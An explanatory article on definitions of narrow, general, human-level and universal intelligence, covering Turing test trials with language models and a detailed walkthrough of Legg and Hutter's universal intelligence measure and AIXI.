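# Narrow, general, universal and human-level intelligence in AI research

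## The terms and where they came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) describe systems by how many kinds of task they can handle and how well. A *narrow* system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks but fails on others. A system with *general intelligence* is competent across many different kinds of task, including some it wasn't built for. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine with general intelligence, and most people who use the term judge the machine against humans. *Human-level AI* matches people on some stated set of abilities, and *superintelligence* far exceeds any human. *Universal intelligence* is a mathematical measure of the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment is anything the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from, such as a game,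 a puzzle or a job.

Researchers have never agreed on the boundaries between these terms. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a survey about two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and that the same system can still count as AGI under one definition but not under another. This disagreement has become more pressing now that AI companies announce that AGI has arrived or soon will.

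### Breadth and level

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a close match. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the universal measure at full length, use the two players to show what a chess result leaves out. They say that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Nobody tested this, but it hardly needs testing, since any flexibility Deep Blue had came from its engineers.

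Breadth and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. Musser gives two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word) were barely articulate, yet they were general because people could give them almost any kind of request.

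"Narrow" and "general" describe the breadth of a system's abilities. "Human-level" and "superhuman" describe its level of performance, and they mean little without a specified set of tasks, since a calculator is already superhuman at long division. "AGI" usually means a system with broad abilities and roughly human-level performance. "Superintelligence" means broad abilities and performance far beyond the human level. "Universal" extends breadth to its limit, covering every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, most of which no person will ever encounter.

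A general system need not be human-level. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, and it cannot even learn to alternate between two buttons, because its table does not connect its current action with its last one. But it can exploit some regularity in a vast number of simple environments where Deep Blue can do nothing, so it ranks above Deep Blue on the universal measure.

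Human-level intelligence does not imply universal intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human sense organs. A person placed in an arbitrary computable environment would find a very simple pattern, but it is hard to know how they would do with more complex ones. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, and said that only experiments could tell. A machine that matched people on everything people do would not be guaranteed a better universal score than theirs.

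The two-dimensional picture has weaknesses. One is that breadth depends on level, because somebody has to decide how well a system must do a task before it counts as able to do it. Anyone who calls the first language models general has set that standard low. Another is that "breadth" covers both the range of things a system can do today and the range of things it could learn to do. The Kasparov example concerns learning. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a young child, who adapts quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They argue that solving a hard problem at once is mostly a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a huge number of possibilities, so they locate intelligence in learning as fast as the problem allows. A machine that started with a thousand skills but could never acquire another would be broad in the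 first sense but not the second, and several disputes over AGI come down to which sense a writer has in mind.

### What each author wanted the word to do

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?", which seemed too vague to answer, with a game that a machine could win or lose. He did not use the terms narrow, general, universal or human-level intelligence.

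The word "general" entered AI research through the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed from 1957. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal and picked an operation that would reduce the difference between them. The same procedure could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles, provided that a person had first written out the objects, the permitted operations and the differences that mattered. "General" described the method, which was separate from knowledge of any particular problem, but the program's competence remained limited.

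In 1976 Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action", by which they meant action with the same scope as human action. Legg and Hutter quote the part of the definition that requires the system to behave, in any real situation, in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity". They object to this last qualification because they think efficiency, though worth pursuing, is not part of what intelligence means. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

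The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 to name a thesis he wanted to attack, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands things. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers look fluent from outside, but nobody in the room understands a word. "Strong" here doesn't refer to how much a machine can do, since Searle grants the machine a perfect performance. Legg and Hutter reply that if the performance really is identical, whether the machine understands has no practical consequence, and that if understanding does affect performance somewhere, a sufficiently wide test will detect it. Their reply doesn't settle whether the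 machine understands, but it shows why a definition of general intelligence doesn't have to.

"Artificial general intelligence" appears in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud used it for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud was warning about destabilising technologies, so the definition focused on what such machines could replace. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the opposite term, "narrow AI", for programs that perform one function that once required human intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil contrasted it with "strong AI", by which he meant machines of human ability or more. This meaning concerns the level of ability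 and is unrelated to Searle's, but both have been in use since.

The term AGI caught on through a 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The broadcaster TRT World dates the term to that book, but the term is ten years older. TRT World reports that the two wanted a label to distinguish their project from what they called "run-of-the-mill" AI research, and a field explicitly devoted to engineering general intelligence in the short term. They needed the label because the subject was in disrepute. Goertzel told Musser that people who talked about building real thinking machines were seen as nutcases, and Shane Legg, the co-author of the universal measure and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, remembers much the same.

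They offered a loose definition that requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created. It does not compare the system with people. Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that machines would pass on the way to something higher. Usage has since moved away from this definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, observes in the same article that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious. The question about consciousness is Searle's, and it is separate from the breadth of ability that the term AGI describes.

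### The Turing test

Turing's game was the first operational definition in this history, replacing a disputed concept with a pass-or-fail test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, each trying to pass for the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. The interrogator may raise any subject, so the game tests breadth. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

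Programmers tried for decades to build a machine that could pass the Turing test, without success. Several groups then tested language models in an easier version, in which the interrogator questions one witness at a time and has no real person alongside for comparison. Older language models lost the harder three-party game more than 90% of the time. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the controlled trial in which language models first passed it. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, as a separate sample, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes,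 then chose which was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice.

The machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a short list of hand-written rules. The three language models received instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, so 50% means interrogators could not tell the two apart.

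| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The trial included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying, since a result near 50% could mean they were not. They caught ELIZA about three times in four, so they were paying some attention, and guessing alone cannot produce GPT-4.5's 73%. The five-minute limit does not seem to explain the outcome either. Jones and Bergen repeated the trial with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes per game, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the same persona, while LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

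Language models have passed the Turing test by the usual standard. GPT-4.5 would have met Turing's own forecast, which needs only a 30% error rate, even without its persona. But Legg and Hutter argued in 2007 that the test measures humanness rather than intelligence. To pass, a machine needs a detailed model of human knowledge and habits of thought, and it has to hide what it does better than people, for instance by pretending to be slow at arithmetic or by faking typing errors. An intelligent machine that made no effort to seem human would fail. Legg and Hutter also describe a contest in which a judge took a real person for a computer because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

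The trial supports them fairly well. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it is decades ahead on almost any measure of capability. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate without adding to its knowledge. Only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators most often mentioned style when explaining their verdicts, and one of the explanations that best predicted a correct verdict was that the witness had not known something. ELIZA won some games by being rude, which people did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen lean towards reading the test as one of humanlikeness, and Bergen says so outright in UC San Diego's account of the work, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

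Even "humanlikeness" may overstate what the Turing test measures. GPT-4.5 beat real people at seeming human, which should be impossible if the test measured likeness to humans directly. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of a person and an AI, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real undergraduate does. GPT-4.5 had been told to act like an introverted nineteen-year-old, and they add that the human witnesses might have done as well with the same instruction.

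A larger project offers statistical evidence that passing for human is a poor proxy for ability. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, from captioning images to holding a conversation, and had judges sort the human responses from the machine ones in 72,191 trials. A system's skill at imitation had almost no correlation with its scores on conventional measures of AI performance. Most of these judges rated a single response or a finished conversation and could not ask their own questions, so the setting is weaker than Turing's, but a good proxy should still have shown some correlation.

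These are reasons to keep "human-like" and "human-level" apart. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also distinguishes two kinds of likeness, since a system can give the same answers as people but reach them by quite different internal processes. An AI can be human-level, in the sense of matching people's results, without having a human manner or using human processes.

Another objection to the Turing test is that a machine could pass it without being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that merely looks up each reply in an enormous stored table. No one could build a table that size, but the objection only requires that it be logically possible. Legg and Hutter concede that the objection applies equally to their own measure and to every other test of outward behaviour. But if a lookup table could succeed across a huge range of environments, they would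 call it intelligent, however it worked.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and jagged profiles

Most AI testing now uses *benchmarks*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. It needs no human judge during scoring and gives a number instead of a pass or a fail. Unlike Turing's open-ended game, a benchmark keeps the same tasks, so a system may have seen them or similar ones in training, and a high score may reflect memory or a shortcut.

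To compare a system's benchmark score with human performance, researchers need a *human baseline*, the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* explains that early computers gave researchers little reason to make such comparisons, except in chess and Go. The computers were clearly better than people at arithmetic and clearly could not do most other things that people regard as intelligent.

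Whether a model matches human performance can depend on which humans it is compared with. In the Turing trial, LLaMa with its persona beat the human witnesses from Prolific but not the undergraduates. Without a persona, both LLaMa and GPT-4.5 were statistically indistinguishable from people in the Prolific sample but clearly distinguishable in the student sample, where participants may have been able to quiz one another on campus life and current slang. The models were the same and the prompts nearly the same, so the main difference was the people. Aguilera Briones points out more generally that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side may have.

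Reading a machine's score like a person's can also mislead. Someone who does well on a bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, which is why the exam is useful. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted by TRT World, warns that a machine with the same score may not be able to do them.

The link fails because machine abilities are so uneven. They can be far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others, a pattern researchers call a *jagged profile*. In one attempt to grade AI systems by the categories of human mental testing, the systems were strong on tasks that draw on a lot of knowledge and badly deficient in storing long-term memories. Performance can be uneven even within what looks like one skill. In the Turing trial, GPT-4.5 could play a convincing young introvert, but when Jones and Bergen told it only to seem human, it did not find an approach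 nearly as effective. "They have the ability to appear human-like," Bergen told UC San Diego, but perhaps less ability to work out what that would take.

A machine with a jagged profile has no single level of ability. Suppose it scores twice the human baseline on five tasks and half the baseline on five others. Its average is 1.25 times the baseline, so it is above human level under a definition that averages scores. It does not reach human level under a definition that requires matching people on every task, because it falls short on five.

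## Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of universal intelligence

An average over tasks depends on which tasks it includes and how much each one counts. If a machine is much better at some tasks than others, these choices can decide whether it scores above or below a person. Universal intelligence sets both by a fixed rule. It includes every task a computer could simulate and weights each one only by the length of the shortest program that can describe it, without using human scores. To define the measure, Legg and Hutter condense many informal definitions of intelligence into one sentence, then express each part mathematically.

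### From seventy definitions to one sentence

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter list 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. The psychologist Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, defined intelligence as judgement or good sense. Other psychologists defined it as the ability to solve new problems, the capacity to profit by experience, or "the capacity to acquire capacity". Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

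Many of these definitions share three features: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combine the three: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

The seventy definitions agree less than this suggests. In the main paper, Legg and Hutter draw their sentence from ten definitions they chose for their similar views, so we should expect it to fit all ten. The definitions outside that group are a better test. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that all of these help an agent reach its goals, so their sentence covers them without naming them, and also allows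 for abilities that people lack. Lewis Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", leaves abstract thinking to be defined. A definition from 1921 counts "knowledge possessed", and Legg and Hutter ask whether that would make a library intelligent.

These replies are fair, but they depend on Legg and Hutter's choice to define intelligence as the success an agent achieves, whatever produces it. Anyone who thinks of intelligence as a particular set of mental faculties will disagree with that starting assumption.

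### Agent, environment and reward

Legg and Hutter formalise the agent, environments and goals mentioned in the sentence using a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can.

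Rewards tell the agent what its goal is. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understand language. Dog trainers use treats for the same reason. A dog always wants treats, but the trainer can make them depend on almost any trick. Similarly, the agent always tries to get reward, and each environment determines what earns it, so describing an environment also describes a goal. One drawback, which Legg and Hutter know from research on animals, is that a low score may mean either that the agent cannot do the task or only that it was slow to discover what the task was.

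Their example is the Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the environment is everything that produces the coins, tosses them and pays out. The possible actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 or nothing.

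With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best strategy is to guess 1 in every round, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins instead land heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so the best strategy is to always guess 2. An agent that always guesses 1 does badly with these coins, but one that keeps count of the heads and adjusts its guess does well with both kinds. An agent needs this flexibility to do well in "a wide range of environments".

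Formally, an agent is a rule, written π, that gives the probability of each possible next action for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment is a similar rule, written μ, for the next observation and reward. The framework doesn't restrict how either one works internally, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

### Adding up the rewards

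To score an agent in one environment, Legg and Hutter need to say how to weigh rewards received at different times. They describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that averages 0.2 while exploring for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent has earned 90 in total and the second 36. The second overtakes the first after 640 cycles and stays ahead, so which agent is better depends on how long the tester is willing to wait.

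The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per cycle. At a discount of 5%, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 now if it is ten cycles away, and about 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away. The agent effectively looks only about twenty cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because some task will need a longer horizon, whatever the discount rate. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Someone would also have to choose the rate, and each choice would give a different definition of intelligence.

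Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, instead of discounting later rewards. The agent's value in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect, which is always between 0 and 1. Some environments give rewards early and others late, so the full set of environments includes every possible preference between sooner and later rewards, as Legg points out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008).

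The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. One fix is to halve the prize each round, so that a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. This heavily penalizes slow learning. If an agent needs ten rounds to work out the right guess, less than 0.1% of the total possible reward is left by then.

One possible objection is that rewards in the real world need not have a limit. Legg and Hutter accept that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the world, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to make this interpretation. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment. They could not put it under the agent's control, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else.

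### Why only computable environments

The set of all possible environments, which includes every rule of the kind that μ stands for, is too large to work with. It is uncountably infinite, so some environments have no finite description and cannot be used for tests on a computer. Most environments in the set would also be infinitely complex, with little structure for any agent to learn.

Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This leaves infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. They can include chance events such as a fair coin toss, because a program can state that each side has a probability of one half even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter argue that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but an ordinary computer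 could eventually compute anything they can. If physicists did find an incomputable process, a computable approximation would still describe the world accurately over a huge range of situations.

### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter then combine an agent's values in all these environments into one number. They cannot use a plain average because there are infinitely many environments. Equal positive weights, however small, would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero.

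Any workable set of weights must shrink towards zero. Since only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, environments with very long descriptions must get very small weights. This does not determine how quickly the weights should fall, or whether a simple environment should outweigh a slightly less simple one. To decide this, Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

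Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question: what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10, because the number in position k is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the first four positions, then 58 in the fifth. It is 2k plus an extra term that equals zero in positions one to four. A different extra term could produce any other fifth number, so the first four numbers alone give no reason to prefer 10. People choose 10 because 2k is simpler, and that answer is scored as correct.

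An agent in an unfamiliar environment is in the same position. Many hypotheses about the environment fit what it has seen so far, and it has to choose which ones to act on. If simple environments carry more weight in the final score, agents that favor simple hypotheses will score higher on average.

The words "on average" are important because a less intelligent player can do better in a particular game. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note, and if the player says no, the questioner keeps it. The questioner then does the same with each remaining note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.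 Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given the evidence, and the measure reflects this because it gives less weight to the game with the hidden exception, which takes longer to describe than the game without one.

Weighting environments by their simplicity is the most disputable step in the derivation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter defend the razor on the grounds that people generally regard it as rational and that intelligence tests reward it. That is evidence about what people call intelligent, but it does not establish that simple hypotheses are more often true.

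The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which roughly says that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not weight all environments equally, so the theorem does not apply. They are right, but this also means that a good learner's advantage over a bad one depends on weights that favour some kinds of environment over others.

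### Measuring simplicity

To use Occam's razor in a formula, Legg and Hutter need a numerical measure of an environment's complexity. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine (in effect, a programming language). A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random coin flips has a high K, because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

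This is because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings. The number of possible strings doubles with each extra bit of length, and so does the number of possible programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

Because an environment is a rule rather than a string, Legg and Hutter imagine all the environments in a numbered list and define an environment's complexity, K(μ), as the length of the shortest program that prints its number. They cannot use the number itself as the measure of complexity because, as Legg explains, 2 to the power of 1,000 is enormous but very easy to specify, while a much smaller number made of a hundred random binary digits contains more information.

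The weight of an environment is then 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. Legg interprets this weight as the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular three-bit program, for example, has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, use this fact to sample environments from random bits. Short programs turn up more often, so a plain average of the agent's scores already includes the weighting. This weighting differs slightly from the original definition because several programs can describe the same environment, and any of them can turn up, not only the shortest.

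The reference machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1.

### The formula and a toy case

The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum, over all admissible environments μ, of its value in each environment multiplied by the weight of that environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol Υ is the Greek capital upsilon. V measures the ability to achieve goals, the sum over all μ covers the wide range of environments, and the weight applies Occam's razor. Since no value exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, every agent scores between 0 and 1.

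Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 10 bits long, and two agents tried all three. The first agent, a specialist, performs perfectly in the most complex environment and poorly in the others. The second, a simple learner, does moderately well in the two simple environments and poorly in the complex one.

| Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's contribution | Learner's value | Learner's contribution |
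|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.150 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 1.0 | about 0.001 | 0.1 | about 0.0001 |
| Total | | | about 0.038 | | about 0.213 |

The learner scores more than five times as high as the specialist. The two agents would tie at 0.4 in a plain average of the three values, so the whole difference comes from the weights. The 10-bit environment has 1/256 of the weight of the 2-bit one, so the specialist's perfect score there adds no more to its total than an improvement of 0.004 in the 2-bit environment would.

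The example simplifies the formula by using only three environments, whose weights add up to about 0.376. In the real formula, the remaining weight belongs to infinitely many other environments, in which either agent might do well or badly. A real environment would also need a program much longer than two or three bits on any ordinary reference machine.

### Complexity is not difficulty

The formula gives less weight to environments that take more to describe, as measured by K, but these are not necessarily harder to do well in. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with complex relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its K is very high, and no agent could easily predict what it would observe next, but even an agent that does nothing would get the maximum reward.

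They suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. An environment can then be far more complex than it is difficult, as in the example above, but it cannot be much more difficult than it is complex. This is because, given a short program for an environment, another short program could in principle search every possible course of play for a good strategy. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a program that searched every line of play to the end would also be short, although no computer could finish running it. By this standard chess is not especially difficult, so the word seems to mean something different here than it does to a chess player.

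Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor is about which hypothesis is likely to be true, whether or not its details matter for earning reward. If two environments always give reward, the one with the shorter description is the likelier hypothesis, even though both are equally easy. Legg concedes that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution instead "may have some merit" and notes that a similar rule works well in some prediction algorithms.

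### How simple agents rank

No program can compute K exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. To show that the measure behaves sensibly, Legg and Hutter use the formula to argue how a few simple agents would rank.

An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom of the scale because it cannot exploit any pattern, however obvious. It still collects reward in environments that give it regardless of what the agent does, and an agent that was trying to fail could score even lower.

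Deep Blue also scores very low because it excels only at chess, which takes more bits to specify than the simplest environments and so has a small weight. Legg notes in his thesis that a program that can learn to predict only two sequences, an endless run of zeros and an endless run of ones, would rank above Deep Blue, because those sequences have extremely short programs. He calls this counterintuitive but argues that such cases arise only with artificial systems, since any person who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. He also concluded in 2008 that, by this measure, AI research had gone backwards, because it had moved from weak general programs to powerful specialised ones.

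The table-based learner ranks next, since it picks up regularities that the random agent and Deep Blue both miss. An agent whose table covers the last two cycles ranks above it, because it can learn to alternate between two buttons, which the basic learner cannot. But the longer table has many more entries to fill, and when rewards halve every round, filling them uses up the early rounds, when rewards are largest. Legg and Hutter claim only that the agent with more memory does better in general, not that it does better in every environment.

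The next agent also plans ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate the advantage of this with a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest, which brings a small reward, or climb, which brings none. At the top, it slides down and gets a reward sixteen times as large as resting would bring in that cycle. All the rewards halve with each cycle, but climbing and then sliding still brings more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb.

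Each improvement lets the agent exploit another kind of pattern. Short programs can produce these patterns, so the agent's gains come in environments with relatively large weights. Legg and Hutter admit that more sophisticated agents are hard to rank by theory alone.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, scores highest on this measure. It treats every computable environment as possible and gives each a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so environments that don't fit the evidence become less likely. It then considers every action it could take, every response that might follow, every action after that, and so on, and calculates the total reward it can expect, averaged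 over the environments that remain possible. It takes the action with the highest expected total and repeats the calculation in the next cycle. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries something new when what it may learn is worth more than the reward it gives up, and stops exploring when it is sure enough about its surroundings.

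According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same prior, but AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. For example, suppose there are two doors, one leading to a heaven of constant reward and the other to a hell with none, and the agent can never come back. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. Before its first choice, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so an agent that always picks the right door in one will end up in hell in the other. AIXI can do no better than choose the door that is right in the more probable environment.

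*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, although adding deliberate exploration can ease the problem. This contradicts some researchers' conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment it met.

AIXI also cannot be built, because its calculations would take unlimited computing power. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

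AIXI's top score is not evidence that Υ measures intelligence. By their own account, Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to fit AIXI's equations, which guaranteed that AIXI would score highest. They had also proposed almost the same one-sentence definition two years earlier, in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). The survey of seventy definitions therefore works better as a justification of the measure than as an account of how they found it. Legg recognises that the measure needs this justification, writing that nobody can claim a ranking built around AIXI defines intelligence until somebody has shown how it relates to what people mean by the word.

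### What the definition leaves out

The formula depends only on what an agent does. Some researchers in the survey disagree with this approach, including Ricardo Gudwin, who thinks a test of intelligence must also examine a system's structures and algorithms. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. They also apply their reply to Searle to consciousness, emotion and creativity, which matter to them only to the extent that they affect performance.

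Even a measure of behaviour must specify which system it applies to. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no experience. Genewein and colleagues argue that its proper counterpart in current AI is therefore a model's architecture together with its training algorithm. A trained language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same text.

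The definition also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter call resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition. If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent is subject to them anyway, so the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, say because somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They make the same complaint about a rival test that uses only problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. An agent that broke through that limit would surely be more intelligent, but the test could not measure the difference. The definition does favor agents that learn from fewer observations, since they will usually collect more reward.

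The AI researcher Pei Wang takes the opposite view. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to the environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter in emphasising adaptation, although Legg and Hutter's survey already quotes the idea from his earlier work. AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal measure, but it never runs short of computing power, so it would hardly count as intelligent under Wang's definition. The disagreement is about whether coping with scarcity is part of intelligence or only a condition under which people and machines have to exercise it.

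Legg and Hutter's definition also leaves out any comparison with people. An IQ score measures how someone performed relative to a population. A population of machines would change every time somebody built a better one, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. They were wary of tests that favour human senses and habits. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a tester who relied on sight could underrate them.

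The universal intelligence scale is absolute, so it does not define a human level, and nobody knows where people would fall on it. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, still use universal intelligence as the theoretical background for discussing more and less intelligent machines, but say they do not use the score literally. They instead define AGI by comparison with people, requiring roughly the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

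## What proofs and trials show about the universal measure

The universal scale is absolute only after someone chooses a reference machine, because program lengths depend on the machine. In the toy case above, the learner beat the specialist by 0.213 to 0.038 because the only environment where the specialist did well took ten bits to describe. Suppose a second machine has a one-bit command for that environment but needs five and six bits for the other two. Both agents still earn the same reward in each environment.

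| Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine | Weight on second machine | Specialist's contribution | Learner's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Total | | | about 0.505 | about 0.077 |

The specialist now scores more than six times as high as the learner.

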